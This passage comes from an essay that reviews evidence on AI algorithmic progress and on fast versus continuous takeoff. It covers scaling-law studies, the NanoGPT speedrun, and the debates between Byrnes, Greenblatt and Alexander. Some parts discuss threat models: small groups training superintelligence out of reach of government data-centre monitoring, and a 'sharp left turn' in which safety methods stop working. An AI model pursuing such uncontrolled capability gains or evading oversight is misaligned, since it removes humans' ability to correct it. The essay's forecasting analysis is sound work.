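| Optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network during training | 1.67-fold |
| Method of encoding each word's position | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, which transforms signals inside the network | 1.17-fold |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying the gains from individual improvements exaggerates the total, because components work better with others of their own generation. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, they found a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, compared with the 3.55-fold loss they expected from multiplying the separate results. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do far worse than it did in the Model T.

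They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. At this small scale, the transformer with all its refinements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

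### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the gap by training both kinds of network at many sizes. The loss followed a simple curve:

loss = 1.9 + *A* ÷ *C*^α

*C* is compute and *A* is a constant for each kind of network. The 1.9 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The exponent α determines how much extra compute helps, and was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

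That small difference means that halving the part of the loss above 1.9 takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the transformer but about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. Each halving makes the transformer's advantage about 18 times larger. Even within the range of the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. By contrast, the transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the newer components help about equally at every scale.

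The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised on how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The mistake made little difference at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but it wasted a lot of compute in much larger training runs.

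Extending these curves to the compute levels of 2023 gives the following totals:

| Source of the gain since LSTMs | Gain | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. Ho's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, many small innovations, or errors in their own curves.

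Scale-dependence can mislead people who measure progress. Suppose a new method is 5 times as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute), and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² FLOPs, it is 320 times as efficient. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months, so going from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOPs takes about ten years. If nobody has another idea in that time, people who compare new models with the old method will still find that efficiency doubles every 20 months, while people who compare them with the new method will find no progress.

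Gundlach and colleagues report a real case of this with mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only some parts of the model process each word. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

One large idea can produce a smooth progress curve if its benefits grow with compute and compute grows smoothly. This weakens the inference, which people on the continuity side might like to make, that a smooth curve is the sum of many small ideas.

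### How far the curves reach

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers a network learns, while the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 124 million. To reach 2023 levels, the curves must extend to about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. Ho, who reassessed his own estimate in an essay for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating".

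The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large changes still accounted for most of it in every version they tried, so the concentration of progress in those changes is a firmer result than the 3,360-fold total.

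The concentration could also be overstated, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings might steepen the LSTM's curve and shrink the transformer's advantage. The estimate for 2017, which requires a shorter extrapolation, is somewhat reassuring because it puts the transformer's advantage at 77-fold, not far from the 60-fold in Ho's study.

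Ho finds the case for scale-dependence substantial but not decisive. He takes it seriously partly because models from different years look so similar. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, are almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain it. He thinks better data and a few scale-dependent changes were both important, but he isn't sure that even these account for the whole gain.

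### Whether companies have secret ideas

If large ideas were common and companies could keep them secret, some companies should get much better results than others from the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests for such differences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to split the differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into parts explained by compute, release period and developer, and an unexplained remainder.

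The paper did find some evidence of company secrets. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. But the differences within companies were nearly as large. After adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company with one decisive secret would presumably use it in all its models, so the wide spread probably comes from choices developers make separately for each model, such as what data to use or what to specialise in.

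Some of these advantages probably don't come from new algorithms either. In a method called distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, its "teacher", and the usual figures for training compute leave out the compute used for the teacher. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Nobody could use distillation to overtake the teacher with so little compute.

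Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The compute used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while the efficiency gains shared by all developers came to 7.5-fold. This need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who credit two ideas with most of the progress, because the two studies divide the credit differently. Nearly all the models in the newer study, by Mertens and colleagues, are transformers, so it estimates what compute can do for a transformer. A field that had stayed with LSTMs would have gained much less from the same increase in compute.

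The result favours Hanson's view on whether one group can leap ahead, at least for 2022 to 2025. The largest advantages held by individual companies helped make small models cheap but did little to advance the frontier. However, the data end about half a year after the first reasoning models appeared, so they would not show the effect of a secret that mattered only later.

### A contest with 77 records

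The NanoGPT speedrun documents small ideas in more detail. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and they publish the code for each record. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup that averages less than 5% per record.

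METR also used Claude to help sort the records by how hard each idea was to find. Shallow and moderate ideas contributed about a 21-fold speedup, while deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only about 1.5-fold. One contestant gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released software library. This seems to fit Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements.

But METR graded what each contestant had to do, and an easy step can import someone else's difficult idea. METR notes that the software library in that example is sophisticated. When it sorted the same records by origin, it found a 6.7-fold speedup from ideas that contestants imported unchanged, 3.0-fold from ideas they adapted, and 1.6-fold from ideas they invented. The records also omit failed attempts. The contest fixes the data, the approximate model size and the target, which rules out many of the largest changes.

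Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) studied the same contest and drew nearly the opposite lesson. It also found that most records were modest improvements, but it emphasized how little they add up to over a longer period. Much of the contest consisted of catching up with techniques that researchers had discovered since GPT-2. The speedup comes to about 1.6-fold a year if it is spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, compared with about 6.5-fold a year over the contest's own 22 months.

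Gundlach found no record in the contest whose benefits clearly grew with scale. The gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters were about as large as in one with 124 million, and if anything slightly smaller. He concludes that a few great algorithms matter most for efficiency, because the many small ones give only a slow, steady gain. METR and Gundlach can agree about the size of nearly every step and still disagree about what drives the field, because the contest contains no event like the arrival of the transformer to compare with the small steps.

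### Data and post-training

All these estimates of algorithmic gains leave out much of what developers improve. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Companies spend billions of dollars on data and have moved from raw web pages to text they filter heavily or generate with other models.

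Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models from scratch on combinations of model designs and public datasets from different years, then comparing their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs of compute, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, while the change in model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Here too, multiplying the separate gains exaggerates the total. The product is 44-fold, but the newest design with the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

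Data work probably consists of many small improvements. People choose sources, write filters and remove duplicates, and little of it would fit on Hanson's single page. But data work may help large models less. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity, so their trainers must choose text carefully, while a large model can learn from almost anything. They also think their test undervalues work on model design, much of which makes very large training runs possible. If an improvement prevents failures that happen only in very large runs, testing it in a small run will show no gain.

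After examining training data himself, Gundlach became less inclined to credit its quality for gains in efficiency. Later developers matched GPT-2's results with much less training, but he thinks they did so partly by using more text and repeating it less often. He guesses that better text, in the same quantity, improved efficiency two- to fourfold.

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoner, is harder to measure. In one important method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces successful attempts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) says that this method, applied to models that reason step by step, probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years. A study cited by Gundlach and colleagues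 equates the gain from early reasoning models with that from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning looks like one large idea, and its effect probably depends on scale. Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of producing even one success to learn from, while a model that succeeds once in 20 has a 96% chance. The same training method would therefore be almost useless for the weaker model and very effective for the stronger one. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks this dependence on scale is likely but says that nobody has measured it cleanly. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning began to work partly because the underlying models had become good enough to earn some reward.

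### The same finding, two forecasts

Steven Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm (a basic approach to AI other than LLMs) to bring a sudden takeoff, sees this history as mild support for his view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he credits the transformer with a huge gain and guesses that all later improvements to the core learning algorithm have together brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts data, longer inputs and reasoning training separately.

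Byrnes thinks that people soon get close to the best possible efficiency for an approach, given their data and hardware. He therefore forecasts that a new kind of AI could go from its first success to nearly its full strength in a short time. If every approach instead needed thousands of person-years of improvements, which together raised its efficiency by many orders of magnitude, the first working version of a new kind of AI would be weak and the world would see it improve slowly.

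Byrnes associates this premise with Paul Christiano, who draws the opposite conclusion from it. In 2018, Christiano wrote that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could plausibly come close to the best machine learning of 2017 within three years. Christiano thinks that because people find the available improvements quickly, none are left that would let a newcomer make a sudden jump. Byrnes thinks paradigm changes are an exception because they can stay undiscovered for a long time, and he expects the jump to come from one of them.

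He says that he has no experience training LLMs, that he wrote the piece quickly, and that analogies of this kind are weak. Readers also disputed his total. One listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that the study by Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser that the reader thought gave about a twofold improvement by itself. One of the study's authors replied that these techniques are important, but that the study only covers the period up to mid-2023.

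Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. He suggests that the saving might break down like this:

6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

The breakdown is plausible, but he chose the factors to fit the total, so it shows only that his story is possible. Data is also the largest factor in it, and Byrnes expects the next paradigm not to depend on training data. If he is right, that factor would have no counterpart in the next paradigm.

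Another reader took the findings of Gundlach and colleagues as evidence for a slower takeoff. If most gains need more compute, AIs doing AI research on a fixed supply of chips will probably run out of large improvements before the process can sustain itself. Ho also came to think such a runaway process less likely, though he doesn't rule it out. These forecasts are compatible with Byrnes's because they concern different events. Software progress on LLMs could be slow without more compute, and a different kind of AI could still arrive suddenly.

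Forethought argues that, even for LLMs, the dependence of efficiency gains on scale can move a forecast in either direction. It uses an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which gave higher totals, to compare a 21,400-fold gain with growing compute to a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the remaining gain still comes from the transformer. If the future resembles the past, progress without new chips will therefore be slow.

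But scale-dependence is also a reason to doubt that the future will resemble the past. Each level of compute may make a new set of ideas useful, and the number of ideas available at 10¹⁸ FLOPs is weak evidence of how many there are at 10²⁷ or 10³². Forethought points out that some improvements may also be more scale-dependent than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They treated the gain from mixture of experts as a constant twofold, while two other studies estimated it at 7-fold and 20-fold at large scales and found that it keeps growing with scale.

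The timing of a discovery therefore matters as much as its size. In the made-up example above, the new method appeared when researchers were using 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so its 320-fold advantage took ten years to emerge. If nobody had thought of it until they were using 10²² FLOPs, the whole gain would have been available at once, and the same idea would have produced a sudden jump instead of gradual progress.

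Long delays should be rare for ideas like the transformer, because their growing advantage also makes them easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without the transformer. If a good transformer would then be 1,000 times as good as an LSTM, even a badly built one might be 100 times as good, and somebody would soon stumble on it. This supports the continuity side, but Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms perform worse than existing ones at small scales and better at large ones. Researchers who test ideas on small models would reject these algorithms, and only a group that could afford large experiments would discover their advantage.

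Byrnes's new paradigm would have to stay undiscovered for a different reason, because he expects it to need so little compute that almost any laboratory could test it. Ho asks why nobody has already found innovations that greatly improve performance without more compute, if they are easy to find. Byrnes could answer that half a core is nearly useless, so small experiments with the unfinished parts would give researchers no sign that they were close.

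## Whether current AI systems are on the path to AGI

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff mainly because he thinks LLMs will never become AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If he is wrong and AGI will be a more advanced LLM, that rise is evidence of how progress toward AGI is going. But if AGI will be a different technology, the index could keep rising smoothly for years without indicating when AGI will arrive or how fast it will improve.

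### Whether the first flight has happened

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano's argument turned to the Wright brothers, who first flew their aeroplane in 1903. Yudkowsky saw little use in looking for profitable forerunners, saying, "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." He expects AGI to arrive in the same way. He doubts that anyone in 1902 could have used the long history of travel to predict the flight, even though historians can now fit the Flyer into that history.

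Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, answered with her understanding of Christiano's view. Things do happen for the first time, but as small, poor prototypes, and they change the world only after a lot of investment. On this view, AI has already had its equivalent of the first powered flight. Cotra's example was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. She compared the years since then to the decades in which aircraft slowly became useful. She added that Christiano would expect a smooth trend in the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to reduce, but not in the height people had flown, which almost nobody was trying to raise.

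Even if the first AGI has yet to be built, it need not be a dramatic advance. The Wright Flyer's first flight lasted 12 seconds. Yudkowsky's forecast also requires the first AGI, or one built soon after it, to be extremely capable. Rob Bensinger said that how crude a prototype is depends mostly on the physical facts about that technology. He disagreed that GPT-3 was already doing what human brains do on a smaller scale, but he could understand someone looking at it and reaching that conclusion. That person would have a reason specific to AI for thinking that its equivalent of the first flight has already happened.

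Yudkowsky said at the time that he didn't expect AGI to come from making existing networks larger. He thought it would take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four. This forecast is hard to check because nobody agreed on what counts as a big insight. Someone who counts the reasoning models of 2024 as one could say that LLMs already have part of what he thought was missing.

### Byrnes's case for a new paradigm

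Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* starts from a task no AI could do in June 2025: write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Some people can do this, so some algorithm can. One commenter called it an insane standard for AGI, since almost no human meets it. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example, to show how much room is left above even the hardest exam questions. Another commenter pointed out that Elon Musk couldn't have built such a company at five either, and that he became able to by learning, without needing a new kind of brain. This is a good objection, because a system might fail at the task only because it is immature, not because it is the wrong kind of system.

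Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm running in about 100 million similar units, and that it can't be hugely complicated because the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. Nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are toy models. He concludes that a learning algorithm capable of reaching AGI exists and that researchers haven't found it yet.

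Machine learning researchers may have found some of what the cortex does without recognising it. One reader cited Beren Millidge's opinion that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The same reader noted that several rival designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all share a limit. Another reader, who had modelled deeper regions of the brain, thought that the cortex, roughly like a transformer, builds a predictive model of the world. In that case, LLMs mainly lack the deeper regions, and AGI might be an LLM with some extra parts. Byrnes doubts that adding brain-like components to LLMs would help much. He thinks LLM researchers already know the useful tricks from the rest of the brain, so whatever is missing must be in the cortex. That is hard to judge while nobody knows what the cortex does.

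He also says that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, but he states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it. In 2026 he described the missing ability as a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, and admitted that he found it tricky to predict from this what future LLMs will fail to do. This is the weakest part of his case, and everything that follows depends on it.

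His estimate of the compute is very low. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch, using 1,000 times less compute than developers used to train LLMs in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 around that time with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOPs

Byrnes expects researchers to use closer to ten H100 chips. Ten of these chips perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so training would take 23 days, or about two months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. His own estimate is a couple of weeks. His guess depends on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, so people who don't share those opinions have little reason to accept it. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and governments that monitor only the largest data centres would probably miss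 it.

Besides his limit of about 30 person-years of research, Byrnes gives an estimate in calendar time. He puts the interval between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at two years or less. It could be close to zero if a single training run carries a system past both points in the same week. He explains the speed with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improvement

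People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually assume that improvement is difficult and keeps getting harder, but that AIs doing research will add more than enough effort to compensate. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once the new paradigm works, so he predicts a fast takeoff even without extra effort from AI. He thinks the system may become superintelligent before anyone has sold it or even used it much inside the laboratory, in a world that otherwise looks a lot like today's.

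### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in the comments. He expects any new paradigm to work badly at first, and to work first on a very large computer. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates big chunks of AI research. Byrnes had asked what could hold back a system that is already impressive. Greenblatt answers that the early algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain does to learn the same things, and closing that gap would take time. He also argues that a simple core wouldn't make the work quick, since a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, but getting from there to current models still took many years of research.

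Byrnes thinks neuroscience would speed this up. Once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, he says, they can look up the details in 100,000 existing papers. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely.

They also disagree about what to learn from AlphaZero. Byrnes says that it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt tried to measure the second part. He placed a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so he estimated that the climb took 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, at around the level of the best humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb would take much more:

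(7.5 − 2) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4.6 tenfold increases, or about 38,000 times as much compute

A company that already uses all the compute it can get would need years to increase it that much. But a group that had just trained a skilled system with Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOPs would need less than 10²⁷ FLOPs for the same increase. That is about 38 times as much as GPT-4 took, and the largest companies can probably supply it already. Greenblatt concedes that scaling up could be quick if the data centres built for LLMs are still there. His argument for a slow climb is therefore strongest if the first working version already needs an enormous amount of compute, which Byrnes denies.

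Greenblatt's other main objection is that developers could mix the new method with LLMs. Nearly any paradigm can learn partly from human examples, and developers would want this because it would give them a useful and profitable system sooner. The new method would then join the existing trend, perhaps accelerating it, instead of starting a separate one. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would help. An LLM learns to write a phrase in the contexts where it often sees people write it, whereas a person who hears a remark she doesn't understand says "huh?", and he thinks a module that made her repeat the remark would hinder her learning. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another's behaviour, whether one calls it imitation or prediction, and that a system can get much more from human data when it sees far more of it than any person does, as LLMs do.

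Byrnes says a mixed system that is no better than an LLM doesn't count against his prediction of a short interval, because the interval begins only when the new paradigm does impressive things that LLMs can't. But the better LLMs get, the later the interval begins. Suppose a new method improves steadily from useless to superhuman over ten years. If LLMs are a fifth of the way up that range, the new method will be ahead of them for eight years before it becomes superhuman. If they are nine tenths of the way up, it will be ahead for only one. In the second case, Byrnes's prediction would come true even though nothing sudden had happened, and people would already be used to AI nearly as strong.

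He also compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo, but warned that the analogy was imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that it implies LLMs will automate a substantial part of human work before a successor overtakes the best people. On this analogy, the successor would take a year or two and vast computing resources to do so, which is very different from a small group succeeding with a few chips.

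Greenblatt doesn't rule out sudden jumps in AI progress. In 2025 he gave about a 3% chance to an extreme case where a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one happens at any point before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

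### How far away a new paradigm might be

Many people who think LLMs can't become AGI conclude that AGI is distant. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) argues that this conclusion depends on how new the paradigm has to be. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Well-known sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs, which are fairly recent. AGI could therefore build on most of the same earlier work as today's systems.

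To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a situation will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. His numbers fit this formula, where *a* is the number of years since the last advance of a given size:

chance of another within *r* years = *r* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

Alexander works out the wait for advances as big as LLMs and deep learning. The other two rows apply the same rule to other advances on his list:

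| Last advance of this size | Years ago, in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformers and LLMs, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on which row of the table is used. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer is more than 81 years away. It estimates the wait for any advance of that size, which might not be the one required for AGI. But a rough rule is enough to support Alexander's modest conclusion that people who expect a new paradigm shouldn't feel safe for the next few years.

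Byrnes would agree with the warning. In 2025 he guessed that the new paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away. One commenter objected that without the success of LLMs there would be no good reason to expect it even within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another replied that compute had only just become cheap enough for researchers to search for it by trying many ideas, each with as much computation as a brain performs in a human lifetime. That commenter estimated this amount at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, costing about $200,000 in 2025 and about $30,000 five years later.

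Alexander disagrees with Byrnes about what happens next. In the past, he says, new paradigms let progress continue after extra compute stopped improving the results of an old one. If LLMs stall, he expects laboratories to spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, and then progress to resume where it stopped, at about the same rate. He therefore thinks LLM trends are the best guide to the future even if LLMs never become AGI.

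The idea that a new method would continue the old trend fits poorly with another of Alexander's points. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and he says that most of that time went into scaling up, which laboratories wouldn't have to do again. They could give a new method enough compute for a model the size of a human brain almost at once. But a much more efficient method that starts with that much compute could land far above the old trend. Progress would resume at the old rate only if the new method were just slightly better than LLMs when laboratories switched to it. New methods may usually start that way, but Byrnes disputes that this one would.

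### Proofs and failures in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

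People who think LLMs lead to AGI can point to the speed and originality of AI's work in mathematics. In August, an unreleased version of Claude produced a new result about primes, and Scientific American noted that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof of the hypothesis came about three months later. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the magazine that the August problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. According to Anthropic, the August result was a by-product of asking the model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the model needed some encouraging prompts.

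Alpöge did a lot of the steering in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler setting and steered towards one in which two ideas might combine. But he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, which counts against one of Byrnes's predictions. In 2025, Byrnes expected LLMs to remain research aids like programming libraries and search engines, which don't suggest crucial steps in famous proofs.

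It counts less against Byrnes's main claim. He had explained earlier in 2026 how he interprets AI mathematics. Mathematicians spent about 200 years building modern number theory, and an LLM absorbs that work from their writing. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in a 72-hour training run that used no human games. He thinks LLMs add a little to what people have built but don't build anything comparable themselves. Training by trial and error can make the addition look larger than it is. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will, in practice, never solve a 20-step problem. If training raises this to 95%, the model will often succeed, even though it could already get each step right some of the time.

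Nobody can yet tell whether the Riemann proof contains major new concepts. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, no human understands the proof. Byrnes's view will be much harder to hold if mathematicians eventually find a new theory in the proof, but he can keep it if they find familiar ideas combined on an enormous scale.

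Hong's tests of everyday work at Epoch AI, from the same month, seem to give Byrnes more support. In research tasks, the six models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The proofs and these failures could come from the same kind of system. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem has a 1% chance of being correct. With a reliable checker such as Lean, it can make 500 attempts and have a 99% chance of finding a correct one. Without a checker, it has to judge its own work, and if it simply submits its first attempt, its chance is 1%. Most research has nothing like Lean. People who expect LLMs to become AGI can say that judgement is another skill that will improve with training, as others have.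 Byrnes can say that LLMs will always lack good judgement over a long project with no answer key. The November results are compatible with both views, but the proofs have reduced the number of things a sceptic can say LLMs will never do.

### Becoming AGI or building it

Even if LLMs never become AGI, they could still invent the system that does. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will be the main route to full automation of AI research. He gave only about a 30% chance, with less confidence, that scaled-up LLMs would be the route to superintelligence. If both estimates assume AGI before 2035, they imply at least a 35% chance that LLMs will automate AI research but something else will become superintelligent.

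LLM trends are useful for different things in each case:

| Route to AGI | Evidence about when it arrives | Evidence about how fast it then improves |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs become AGI | Strong | Strong |
| LLMs design a different kind of AI | Fairly strong, from their skill at AI research | Weak |
| People find a different kind of AI first | Weak | Weak |

Byrnes doubts that LLMs will find the new paradigm by themselves, but says he isn't sure he would care if they did, because he mainly worries about what comes afterwards. Hong's results give some support to this doubt. A model that mostly reuses existing ideas could greatly speed up work on LLMs and still be slow to find a different approach. The August result about primes suggests that this limit isn't absolute, at least where a computer can check the answers.

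If LLMs find the new paradigm, they could make the jump sharper. Thirty person-years of research would take 1,000 AI researchers working at human speed about 11 days if they could divide the work perfectly. They couldn't, and Byrnes estimates that each full training run would take a couple of weeks, but the whole interval might still shrink to a few months. But so many researchers would probably also find the weak early versions that Greenblatt expects, and a world that had them would be much less like today's than the one Byrnes describes. A person could trust every LLM trend up to that point and still expect a jump once LLMs had designed their successor.

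## Biological evolution as a guide to AI progress

Nobody has built an AGI yet, so human intelligence is the only general intelligence whose origin anyone can study. Yudkowsky treats its evolution as some of his best evidence that AI progress could be sudden. People who expect continuous progress accept most of the history but think he draws the wrong lesson from it.

### The argument from human origins

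The argument has five steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their biology.
2. Their effects on the world differ enormously.
3. The difference arose quickly by evolutionary standards.
4. Small changes to the design of a mind can therefore produce huge gains in general ability.
5. AI may gain general ability in the same way.

Aligned stretches of the human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98.6% identical, according to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025). The remaining 1.4% is 44 million differences, or about 22 million mutations in each lineage since the two split. Most mutations have no effect on survival, but a small percentage difference can still change a design greatly. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, or two bits, so 22 million positions hold 5.5 megabytes. If only one in a hundred matters, the remaining 55 kilobytes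 are still more than enough for a computer program.

The human and chimpanzee lines split about six million years ago, which is less than 0.2% of the history of life. But by at least one measure the change was gradual, because fossil skulls show brains growing over roughly two million years. *Homo erectus*, for example, had a brain about two thirds the size of ours, lasted for well over a million years and made hand-axes. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks so wide partly because all the species in between have died out.

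When Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI would come first, Yudkowsky replied that *Homo erectus* was a slightly worse human and plainly didn't have two thirds of our effect on the world. The two also disagree about whether an observer could have predicted the rise of humans. Yudkowsky thinks a sensible forecaster 20,000 years ago would have found hand-axes unimpressive compared with livers and wasp stings. Christiano thinks human culture was already changing so much faster than anything before it that the forecaster should have expected more.

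Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew partly on the same history to warn about AI safety. In 2022 he predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. He uses evolution as an example of both. Natural selection never trained our ancestors to build rockets, but their descendants went to the Moon, and this is the only part of his analogy that bears on how fast AI will progress. His example of safety methods failing is that natural selection favoured having many descendants, but people invented contraception.

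### What evolution was selecting for

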